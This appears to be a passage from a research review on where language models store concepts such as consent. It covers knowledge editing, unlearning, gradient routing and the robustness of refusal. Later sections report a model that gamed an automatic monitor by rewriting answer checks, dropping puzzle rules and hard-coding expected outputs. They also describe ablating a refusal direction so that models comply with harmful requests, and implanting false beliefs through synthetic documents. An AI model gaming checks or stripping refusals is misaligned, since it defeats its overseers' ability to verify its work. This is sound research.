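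To check that their methods could detect different mechanisms, the researchers built a task that requires two. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

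The 75 circuits are better thought of as different samples from one mechanism with some redundant routes than as 75 copies of a mechanism. Within each model they share many connections, and the connections specific to one frequency achieved nothing on their own. The tasks were simple, since the only other one was subject–verb agreement, and the researchers didn't examine features inside individual components. Still, if two research groups reported different circuits for consent, that would not be enough to show that the model has two concepts of it. They would also need to show that each circuit fails on stories that the other handles.

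### Degeneracy and multiple realization

Biologists use the term degeneracy for structurally different parts that perform the same function. For example, the genetic code is degenerate because the sequences GAA and GAG both specify the amino acid glutamic acid. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in a 2001 review that degeneracy is widespread in living things, from genes to nervous systems. They distinguished it from strict redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. Degenerate parts may be interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others.

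In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to multilingual versions of the early language models BERT and GPT. They looked for pairs of neurons linked to the same fact, such as the capital of Tanzania. Suppressing either neuron alone barely changed the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowered it a lot. They call these neurons degenerate rather than redundant because each may also store other facts, so deleting one could impair the model's recall of those facts.

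The test doesn't prove that each neuron stores the fact. As with the non-overlapping groups of neurons that could flip an answer, the result may depend on how confident the model was to begin with.

Philosophers of mind call a similar idea multiple realization. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical with one kind of brain state, because people and octopuses may both feel it although their nervous systems are very different. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects, which different physical states can realize. If we treat consent in a model the same way, two quite different heads can realize it, and neither has to be the variable.

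An example from Stephen Yablo, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, shows why a more general description can be better. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the crimson colour caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Likewise, if a model answers "Yes" whenever at least one of two heads registers consent, naming one head as the cause is too specific.

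In 1992, Jaegwon Kim objected to multiple realization using the example of jade, a word that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample we test happens to be jadeite, we learn nothing about nephrite, so we can't draw general conclusions about jade. Kim argued that a mental state with very different realizers would have the same problem. In a language model, studying one head that realizes consent may likewise tell us little about another, even if their outputs usually agree. There could still be one role, but a researcher would have to examine each realizer separately.

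### Three ways for carriers to be related

Whether a model with two carriers of consent has a single variable for it therefore depends on how the carriers are related. Three possible relationships matter most, and ablating one carrier at a time can give the same result for all three.

A and B may be synchronized copies, meaning that an earlier component works out whether Maya consented and both heads pass the result on. To test this, a researcher would change the earlier result and check that both heads change with it. They would then set both heads to "refused" and check whether everything that should depend on consent changes to match, including the answer to the question, the judgment of the blood test and the advice the model gives Maya afterwards. If it all does, and the heads agree on both ordinary and unusual stories, consent is one variable that both heads carry.

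The heads may instead compute the same verdict by different methods. Head A might check that every requirement for consent is met, while head B checks for any sign that one isn't. If so, ablating the components that supply A leaves B's output unchanged, so the heads aren't passing on one shared result. The researcher would then fix A at a neutral value, so that only B carries information about consent, run the model on many kinds of stories, and repeat the test with the heads swapped. If the model's verdicts are the same both times, even on stories unlike those used to find the heads, then A and B are two realizers of one role.

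Finally, A and B may be rivals that happen to agree on ordinary stories. A might register that somebody said yes, and B that somebody agreed freely and knew what they were agreeing to. To separate them, the researcher would again let one head at a time carry the information, but on stories chosen to pull the two ideas apart. With invented results, the model's verdicts might be:

| Story | Only A informative | Only B informative |
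|---|---|---|
| Maya agreed at breakfast | Consent | Consent |
| Maya said no | No consent | No consent |
| Maya agreed at gunpoint | Consent | No consent |
| Maya agreed after the doctor lied about the test | Consent | No consent |
| Maya understood, nodded and held out her arm | No consent | Consent |

On the first two stories alone, A and B would look like copies. The other three show that the model has two variables, one for saying yes and one for free and informed agreement. A few scattered disagreements would be weaker evidence, because a faulty copy would also produce them. A pattern of disagreements that a different rule predicts is stronger evidence for a second variable, especially if later components use the two heads for different purposes.

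Like any patching result, evidence for a single variable would hold only for the kind of stories tested. Nobody has yet run these tests on a value word. A researcher could start with the trained and instructed routes to a value, since they seem to share most of their meaning. The test would disable one route at a time and compare the model's verdicts on cases like the agreement at gunpoint.

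## What happens when only some copies of a concept are edited?

Suppose a hospital decides that a patient's consent expires after a month. A year ago, Maya signed a form agreeing to blood tests, and the hospital's chat assistant still says she has consented. An engineer could try to change the model's weights so that "consent" no longer covers her case. But if several parts of the model represent the concept, the edit may change only some of them.

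Most research on such edits concerns facts, such as which city a landmark is in. It shows fairly clearly how an edit can change a model's answer while leaving the old information in place.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

The best-known editing methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which look for the layers that seem to hold a fact and then change the weights there.

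To find the layers, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a kind of denoising. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". They then run the noisy prompt again, restore the original values at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and calculate

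tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" after restoring − probability of "Seattle" with noise alone

On average, the effects were largest in early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited the MLPs there.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the weights:

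new W = W + (v* − Wk) × uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Here u is a version of k adjusted for how the neurons' activity usually varies together. If we multiply the new matrix by k, the two factors of uᵀk cancel and leave Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as intended. For a different key k′, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (uᵀk′) / (uᵀk), which is small if k′ has little in common with k. The edit should therefore have little effect on where the model places other landmarks. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

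### Why a good place to edit need not be where the fact is

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already predicted correctly, and edited each one at various layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME scored 99% at its usual layer, the sixth, and above 96% at all the others they tried except the last.

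Editing the layer where tracing located a fact generally did not make the edit more successful. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at the edited layer and the edit's success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

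These results are from 2023 and cover small models and short factual prompts, but the explanation is general. Tracing shows which vectors carry a fact when the model runs normally, whereas editing requires a place where a new signal can change the answer. Suppose ten layers each add half a point to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes an eleventh layer add 8 points to "Paris" will change the answer to "Paris", even if that layer never held anything about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME can in this way override what a model has accumulated over five or ten layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and the same would be true of an edit that changed a model's answers about consent.

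### How one layer can outweigh the rest

If a model can retrieve a fact by several routes, it is unclear why editing one layer is enough to change its answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) try to explain this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. In their main example, an edit changes the model's answer about what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They asked whether the edit had erased "radium" from the model or only stopped the model from outputting it.

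They trained a mask, a pattern that sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero. The same mask had to work for 3,000 different edits, making the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and otherwise changing the model as little as possible. They then applied it to edits of facts it had not been trained on. The table shows how often the original answer became more probable than the new one again:

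| Model | After a ROME edit | After a MEMIT edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68% | 70% |

The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the matrix. It had never been trained on these facts, so the answers must have come from information still in the edited model.

Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama contributed to the answer, to see what had kept the original answer from the output. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally did to the original one. Attention heads in later layers then picked up this signal and added far more to the new answer than they had to the original. In Llama the signal was weaker at first, but attention surged in the same way in layers 19 to 21. The later MLPs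 mostly behaved as they had before the edit, though their contribution rose in Llama after the surge. The mask removed the excess attention in both models.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, had seen a single attention head change what it copied after a ROME edit to weights outside that head. Before the edit, which concerned who made a certain controller, the head copied the word "controller" to the end of the sentence. Afterwards it copied "Intel", the new answer.

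Holmov and colleagues also applied their mask while ROME was making new edits, which prevented ROME from relying on the masked weights. Its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits, though not all, evidently depend on those weights.

They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. The experiments support this, but they don't show that the surviving fact is in other layers. ROME adds a term to the old weight matrix rather than replacing it, so the mask may have recovered "radium" from the edited layer itself. One could test this by holding that layer's output at an uninformative value and checking whether the rest of the model still favours "radium".

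### The old answer on another route

Suppression would explain why these methods often change a fact without changing the facts that depend on it, which is a well-known weakness. If the capital of France became Lyon, a model should also answer many other questions differently. An edit that only suppresses "Paris" when the question is about the capital leaves those other answers unchanged.

After an edit that made Hartford the capital of Spain, GPT-J answered "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was a citizen. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced this kind of failure to a second place where the model looks up the same fact.

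When the question names Spain, the model retrieves the capital in its early MLP layers, at the token "Spain". In the question about Picasso, it first has to work out which country is meant. Spain emerges at the last token only around layers 15 to 17, after the early layers have run, so the model retrieves the capital from later MLPs, which the edit didn't change. With a standard method that edits early layers, the model answered 64% of two-step questions correctly when the first step needed the edited fact, but only 3% when the second step did.

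The researchers therefore edited the later layers as well, using two-step prompts. This allowed them to compare the three possibilities:

| Layers edited | Direct questions answered with the new fact | Multi-step questions answered with the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Early only | 88% | 16% |
| Late only | 67% | 23% |
| Both | 99.6% | 28% |

Editing both places works best, but the model still fails most multi-step questions. The late edit also had to use the two-step prompts, since editing the same layers with the direct question raised the multi-step score to only 18%. Knowing where a second copy is may therefore not be enough if the edit doesn't use the kind of question that relies on that copy.

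This can be reconciled with the finding by Hase and colleagues that a fact's location hardly matters for editing, because they measured success mainly with the prompt they had edited, where one strong signal can determine the output. Location matters more when the model retrieves the fact in a way that doesn't depend mainly on that signal.

An edited fact can also cause errors when its signal is too strong. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked it for the currency of his home country. The model answered "China". The new fact had reached the second step, finding the currency, but its signal was so strong that the model gave the country instead.

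### Suppressed information can come back

If an edit only suppresses information, later changes to the model may release it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports this for language models with about half a billion parameters. Researchers cut a fact about the Eiffel Tower out of Qwen2-0.5B and then cut two unrelated concepts. The probability of the correct answer fell from about 95% to 1 in 7,400 after the first cut, then rose to about 1 in 180 and 1 in 130 after the next two (negative log probabilities of 0.05, 8.91, 5.21 and 4.85).

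The fact was still far from recovered, but nobody had trained the model on it again. The paper recommends repeating any test of erasure after every later edit. A hospital, for example, would recheck the rule about old consent forms even after a change that seems unrelated to consent.

Further training can also stop a network from reporting a feature that its internal code still contains. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a toy network small enough for them to follow every feature. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while its internal code stayed fixed. They then measured how often the output for B was higher on an input with B than on one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression lowered this from 0.853 to 0.504,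 and restoring one number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.820.

The bias had kept the output below its activation threshold, but the underlying signal was intact. A cruder repair, which made negative values positive, also increased the output for B, but that output responded mostly to inputs containing a different feature. Getting a model to talk about a removed concept again therefore doesn't prove that the concept has returned. The model must also distinguish cases where the concept applies from those where it doesn't.

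Samanta and colleagues then let the internal code change and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, because B had been interfering with the other features and shrinking it improved the network. A linear probe could no longer find B, but a more flexible one still could, with a score of 0.718, down from 0.931. The result shows that "suppressed" and "erased" are the ends of a scale, and that a linear probe's failure to find a feature doesn't prove the feature has been erased. The researchers stress that it doesn't show that language models behave the same way.

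Some edits to a language model do more than suppress a memory. According to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), a newer locate-and-edit method called AlphaEdit changed a model's memory, whereas two other editors rarely changed more than its output. But the implanted memories were brittle. After the researchers edited the same facts again, many answers reverted to the original, and a third round of edits did not fully restore the new facts.

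### Changing a definition without changing the cases

The hospital wants to change which cases a word covers, which is different from changing a single fact. The closest experiment on ordinary concepts is by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They edited models to give each of 452 concepts the definition of another. A publisher, for instance, would no longer be a company that prints and distributes books. They then asked the edited models whether examples still belonged to their original concepts, such as whether Victoria University Press was still a publisher.

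In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROME produced the new definition with about 92% accuracy, but the model reclassified only about a third of the examples. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on the new definition, reached 100% accuracy on the definition but changed the classification of fewer than 1% of the examples. Such a model could reproduce the hospital's new rule perfectly and still count Maya's old form.

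*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a related asymmetry in knowledge arranged from general to specific. Edits to specific items succeeded most reliably, but their effects spread less far up the hierarchy than the effects of general edits spread down. Correcting the model on Maya's form would therefore be easier than changing its rule about consent, but would probably do less to change how it handles the next patient's case.

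Researchers have begun to edit moral judgments too. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains more than 1,200 edits for testing the available methods. One makes a model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The tests check whether an edit holds when the prompt is reworded and leaves unrelated judgments unchanged. To change what "honest" covers, the new meaning would also have to show up when the model grades an essay, advises a student or decides whether to help someone cheat, even if nobody uses the word.

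### Editing "consent"

No published experiment has tried to change what a value word covers in a model where the parts that carry the concept are known, so the following is inferred from the work on facts and ordinary concepts.

Suppose that two heads, A and B, carry consent, and that each adds 1 point to "Yes" if Maya has consented and subtracts 1 if she hasn't. With her year-old form, both add a point and the score is 2. If an engineer corrects only A, the score is −1 + 1 = 0, which favours neither answer. To bring the score down to −2, as if both heads had been corrected, the edit has to push A to −3, three times its normal size, and possibly further if A has a counterweight. Components that read only A then receive an abnormally strong signal, while those that read only B still receive the signal that the form is valid. Optimising an edit for a single answer encourages such a strong signal,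 which may partly explain why ROME's edits are so strong.

How much better the engineer could do depends on how A and B are related, using the three possibilities from the previous section:

| What the engineer changes | Synchronized copies | Different methods for one verdict | Rival meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | The other keeps the old rule | The other keeps the old rule | The rule enters only one meaning |
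| Both heads | Works if both get the same change | Works, but each needs its own edit | May change a meaning that should stay |
| Something upstream | One edit can change both | There is no shared verdict to edit | There is no shared verdict to edit |
| The whole model, by retraining | Probably changes both | Depends on which methods the examples involve | May leave the meanings in conflict |

Upstream editing is the obvious choice for synchronized copies, because both heads pass on a result computed by an earlier component. There is some evidence that edits to a shared source can spread. Chen and colleagues, who found the degenerate pairs of neurons, also found neurons in multilingual models that are linked to the same fact in several languages. Editing these neurons could change a model's answer about the capital of Tanzania in all of those languages at once. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge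 Representations in Language Models* (2023) describes adding a feature, such as being used for chopping wood, to a model's representation of an object. The model then also became more likely to attribute features that usually accompany the added one to the object, while unrelated features hardly changed.

But an earlier part of the model is "upstream" of later parts only if they depend on it. GPT-J's early layers come before its late ones, yet editing the capital of Spain in the early layers did not change the model's answers to questions that used the late ones.

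When the heads reach the verdict by different methods, they share only their inputs, such as the date on the form. Changing how the model represents dates would also affect its answers about contracts and birthdays, so the engineer would have to make a different edit to each method. A head that checks the requirements for consent needs an added requirement that the agreement be recent, while a head that checks for warning signs needs to count an old date as a warning sign. Deleting one of the heads to simplify the problem would be risky, because degenerate parts often have other functions.

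If different heads represent different meanings of consent, editing all of them could be a mistake. The hospital's rule belongs in the head for free and informed agreement. If the engineer also puts it in the head that registers a yes, the model may deny that Maya ever signed the form, which is false and would make it harder to explain why she needs to sign again. Somebody has to decide which meaning the written rule refers to before anyone edits the weights.

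### Retraining instead of editing

Retraining doesn't require a list of carriers, because training adjusts any weight that contributed to a wrong answer, wherever it is. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared retraining with AlphaEdit by implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, they had another model write 40,000 varied documents that assumed it was true, then trained Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

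The retrained models used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. They usually kept affirming it when told they had just been trained on something false. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim but failed to make the model use it consistently. Document variety mattered a good deal, since training on paraphrases of a single text generalised less well. A lack of variety probably also explains why fine-tuning did so badly on the concept test, where the models were trained only on the new definition.

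A hospital that followed this example would train its assistant on many kinds of text in which consent lapses after a month, including letters, complaints, schedules and advice to nurses. If the hospital trained the assistant only to answer "Did Maya consent?", the parts of the model that determine whether it books the blood test might not change.

Retraining can also leave a model with two versions of a concept. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat gravity as weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the cube when solving physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that a model trained further on an updated fact may give the new answer when asked, but accept both the old and new answers as correct. Likewise, the assistant might say that Maya's consent has lapsed but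 approve a note in which a colleague says it hasn't.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. A one-month limit on consent seems closer to the cake temperature than to the law of gravity, because it is a local rule that a model could easily learn. The belief that silence is consent would contradict far more of the model's earlier training data, so the old meaning would be more likely to resurface.

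### Are values too spread out for a small edit?

Critics of Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search have a broader objection. They think a mind's values consist of many habits, drives and principles, along with ways of settling conflicts among them, and that each of these works as it does only because of the others. On this view, no small edit could give a mind a precise new value, and giving it one might be about as hard as building a mind with the right values from scratch.

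They compare the AI with a person. It might be possible to alter someone's brain so that they work on a math problem for ten minutes, since people take up such tasks all the time. But their other concerns would then return, and they might try to undo the change if they learned of it. A mind that can pursue a temporary goal doesn't necessarily have a slot for its ultimate goal. This also counters Wentworth's point that people redirect their own problem-solving every day.

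An edit can be more localized than the information it overrides. ROME, for example, alters a single matrix and can override information from many layers. This is a weak reply to critics who say values are interconnected, though, because the old information survives and still affects answers that the edit doesn't reach. If the critics are right, there will be many such answers.

A better reply is to retrain the model instead of making small edits. Retraining can change a widely spread concept without anyone knowing where its parts are, and the cake experiment shows that the change can reach tasks quite unlike the training documents. Changing what one word covers is also much less ambitious than replacing everything a mind cares about. The hospital only needs its assistant to apply a time limit to consent, not to value consent more or less.

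This reply answers the objection for a narrow change such as the time limit, but not for Wentworth's larger aim. The experiments implanted claims about the world, and a model that believes a new claim about consent may not act on it when its other values favor a different action. Maya's assistant could accept that her form has lapsed and still book the blood test, because it also values sparing patients delays. To find out whether it would, the hospital would have to test the retrained model on cases where the new rule conflicts with its other values.

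## Can training give a concept a single place?

The hospital's engineer has to search for the parts that carry consent because ordinary training doesn't control where a model stores anything. Every training example can change every weight. Researchers can restrict training so that examples about one subject change only a chosen part of the network. If the restriction works, they know where the model stores that subject without searching.

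Most of this research aims to remove dangerous knowledge by deleting the chosen part of the model before release. The deletion also tests where a concept is located. If the model loses the subject and keeps everything else, the subject was only in that part.

### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm works backwards from each prediction error to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect that error. The result is the gradient, and each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of this backward calculation for chosen examples, while the model made its predictions as usual.

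In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that, whenever the next token was "California", the gradient could pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that coordinate, and adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also among the most closely aligned tokens, although the researchers had never restricted the gradient for them.

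Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once training on the routed examples has built a useful feature in the chosen place, the model also uses that feature on related text. This reduces its errors on that text, which weakens the pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere. If this explanation is right, absorption makes second copies less likely to form.

The deletion tests gave mixed results. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by 1.94 on general web text. A little more training on general text repaired most of the general damage. Even after retraining that also included two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting point on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text. So the neurons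 held something specific to virology, along with much that the rest of the model depended on.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this dependence with a variant called selective gradient masking. They divide the model's weights into forget parameters, which they will delete, and retain parameters, which they will keep. They also sort the training data into three groups:

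| Training data | How the model makes its prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data, labelled as the target subject | With all its weights | Forget parameters only |
| Retain data, confidently labelled as something else | With the forget parameters set to zero | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabelled data | With all its weights | Both |

For forget data, the algorithm calculates the whole gradient and then sets the retain parameters' share to zero. This backward mask keeps the target subject out of the retain parameters. The older method cut the gradient off partway through the network, which disturbed the updates of other weights and still let some forget data change weights outside the chosen part. For retain data, the forward mask leaves out the forget parameters, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the researchers permanently set the forget parameters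 to zero.

They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. They also trained one with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, the forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

To simulate labelling errors, the researchers hid some of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled data and measured how much Spanish got into the retain parameters:

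leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / hidden Spanish tokens

In one run, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. If the researchers had only left the labelled Spanish stories out of training, the model would have learned normally from the unlabelled ones, a leakage of 1. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients from unlabelled Spanish were also largest in the forget parameters, as expected if absorption occurs.

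On Wikipedia, the researchers expressed each loss as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match the result. For biology this share was 99%, so almost nothing specific to biology was left. For general topics it was about 5%, which shows how much the method reduced general performance. For medicine, chemistry and the environment it was 38%. Leaving only the biology articles out of training gave 7% for these neighbouring fields, and leaving out their articles too gave 67%.

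After selective masking, a model needed 350 steps of training on an equal mix of biology and other text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen biology or the neighbouring fields needed the same number. Only 50 steps were needed when the researchers had used a standard method to remove biology after training. Edits to ordinary models are similarly easy to undo, because much of the old information survives them.

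The Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep the localized subject. The small part of the network that learned biology by itself had not learned it well. When the researchers enlarged that part and loosened the masks, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the deletion then removed less. A model that had to learn consent in one head and 64 neurons per layer might learn only a very crude version of it.

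### Larger models and finished models

These models are tiny, but later work has used larger ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, giving each of several subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. With modules removed, the models performed much like models that had never seen those subjects. When only half of the data was labelled, a model with its modules removed was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained without the labelled data was as good as an ordinary model after 85%. Some of the remaining ability is general language skill that any text would teach.

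Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge within models that had already finished their main training. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to every layer and trained them on texts about hazardous biology, with masks like those of Shilov and colleagues. They then removed the new experts and applied a cleanup that scrambles the remaining model's internal vectors for such texts. In a model called Intern-S2, these were the scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%:

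| | Rest of the model not cleaned | Rest of the model cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| New experts in place | 79.4% | 61.9% |
| New experts removed | 64.3% | 29.6% |

Removing the experts lowers accuracy by 15.1 points and cleaning the rest lowers it by 17.5, but doing both lowers it by 49.8. That is 17.2 points more than the two separate drops combined, as expected if the parts can stand in for each other. Accuracy isn't a perfectly additive scale, so the exact figure means little. Still, the training seems to have stored the knowledge in a second place without removing it from the first.

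Jin and colleagues also report that their removal survives further training much better than removal by other methods. In another model, Qwen3.5, the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, they did this training with the new experts attached and removed those experts afterwards, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an outsider retrained the released version.

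### From biology to consent

Consent is harder to label than biology, which has its own articles. Consent comes up in medicine, contracts, photography, data protection and fiction, often without the word. For example, no label marks the sentence in which Maya understands what the doctor wants and holds out her arm. Absorption might help, since a few clear examples could bring in the rest. But the California coordinate also picked up Oregon and Texas. A place trained on consent might likewise pick up permission, promises and signatures, and an engineer who changed it would change those too.

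The forward mask causes a deeper problem because it needs examples that the model should handle without the forget parameters. For biology, these can be articles about history or geography, but almost any text about people dealing with one another may depend on the concept of consent. If such texts go into the retain data, the mask trains the rest of the model to understand consent without the part reserved for it, which creates a second copy. If they all go into the forget data, the reserved part has to learn much of what the model knows about people.

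Deletion would then be a poor test of whether training had isolated the concept. A model without biology should still be good at history, but removing consent should make it worse at medicine, law and fiction either way. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when the target ability overlaps with abilities the model should keep.

Partial separation could still be useful. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective masking for anywhere from none to all of the training, so that biology was mixed with other subjects to different degrees. They then made the models forget biology by three standard methods, without deleting any part of them. For the same amount of forgetting, the best separated models lost about a quarter as much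 general ability as the ordinary one under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. Masking may have changed the models in other ways too, but the result suggests that an engineer could edit consent with fewer side effects even if training only partly separated it from other concepts.

A value also involves what a model does, and the closest experiment on this concerns cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat at in several ways, such as replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. An automatic monitor detected only that trick. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model learned to drop one of the puzzle's rules instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts. In another run,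 they let flagged attempts change only a set of newly added neurons. The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training. After they deleted those neurons, it cheated on only 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before any of this training.

The deleted neurons held more than one trick. With them in place, the model also cheated at programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, which it had no chance to practise in the puzzles. But this extra cheating almost disappeared in four of five further versions of the prompts, so the neurons' effect depended partly on the format. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for absorption. In the puzzles, the model may never have discovered other tricks because the flagged one already earned reward.

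The model picked up this narrow, unwanted habit mostly during one short period of training. By analogy, a company could more plausibly isolate a model's habit of booking procedures without asking the patient than the concept of consent, which a model learns throughout training.

### A labelled direction for every concept

Another approach gives concepts fixed places without reserving any weights for deletion. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and had an automatic annotator label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to represent each concept as its own direction just before the step that produces the logits. A simple edit can then strengthen or weaken a concept. Performance dropped slightly, and the drop didn't grow with the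 size of the model.

Because these directions come after all the ordinary layers, they determine where a concept affects the next word, but not where the model computes it. Some information also reaches the output through a channel with no labelled concepts. If consent were on the list, an engineer could turn its direction down and the model would probably write less about consent. But the model might still take Maya's refusal into account, since earlier layers may already have used it to decide what to recommend.

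### Easy to change and easy to break

If training did give the concept of consent a single location, the hospital could inspect it easily and could introduce the one-month rule by retraining only that part of the model. But anyone with access to the weights could also delete the concept, and careless compression could damage it.

Refusals of harmful requests already have this weakness. Several directions in a model contribute to refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed just one of these directions from each of four chat models, and the models complied with far more harmful requests. Having several carriers therefore doesn't protect a concept if all of them are needed or if they depend on a common source. The damage doesn't require access to the weights, either. All six kinds of manipulative prompt that Coalson and Hong tested weakened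 the same direction.

Their remedy is to add redundancy through training. They find a direction that refusals depend on, block it, and train the model to refuse without it, so that the model has to develop another. They then block both and repeat. After this training, the manipulative prompts succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered most harmless requests. *NeuronGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to neurons, suppressing the ones that matter most for safety during training so that others develop the same function. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) also aims to spread refusal more widely, and suggests that its method might do the same for other abilities.

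What protects a value from an attacker also protects it from its developer. Suppose a model has n copies of consent, an attack disables each with probability d, and an edit succeeds on each with probability e. If the copies are independent,

chance that at least one copy survives the attack = 1 − dⁿ

chance that the edit changes every copy = eⁿ

With d = 0.1 and e = 0.9, a value stored in a single copy has a 90% chance of surviving an attack and a 90% chance of being completely edited. With three copies, the value survives 99.9% of attacks, but only 73% of edits change every copy. Feeding all the copies from one source would make editing easy again, but an attack on the source would then disable them all.

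The best balance probably depends on the part of the concept. A hospital may revise its one-month limit next year, so that rule could sit in a small module that is easy to replace. Nobody should need to revise the principle that a patient who says no has not consented, so redundancy is worth the trouble it causes there. The module for the one-month limit would still have to work with a concept of consent spread through the rest of the model, and nobody has yet trained a model this way.
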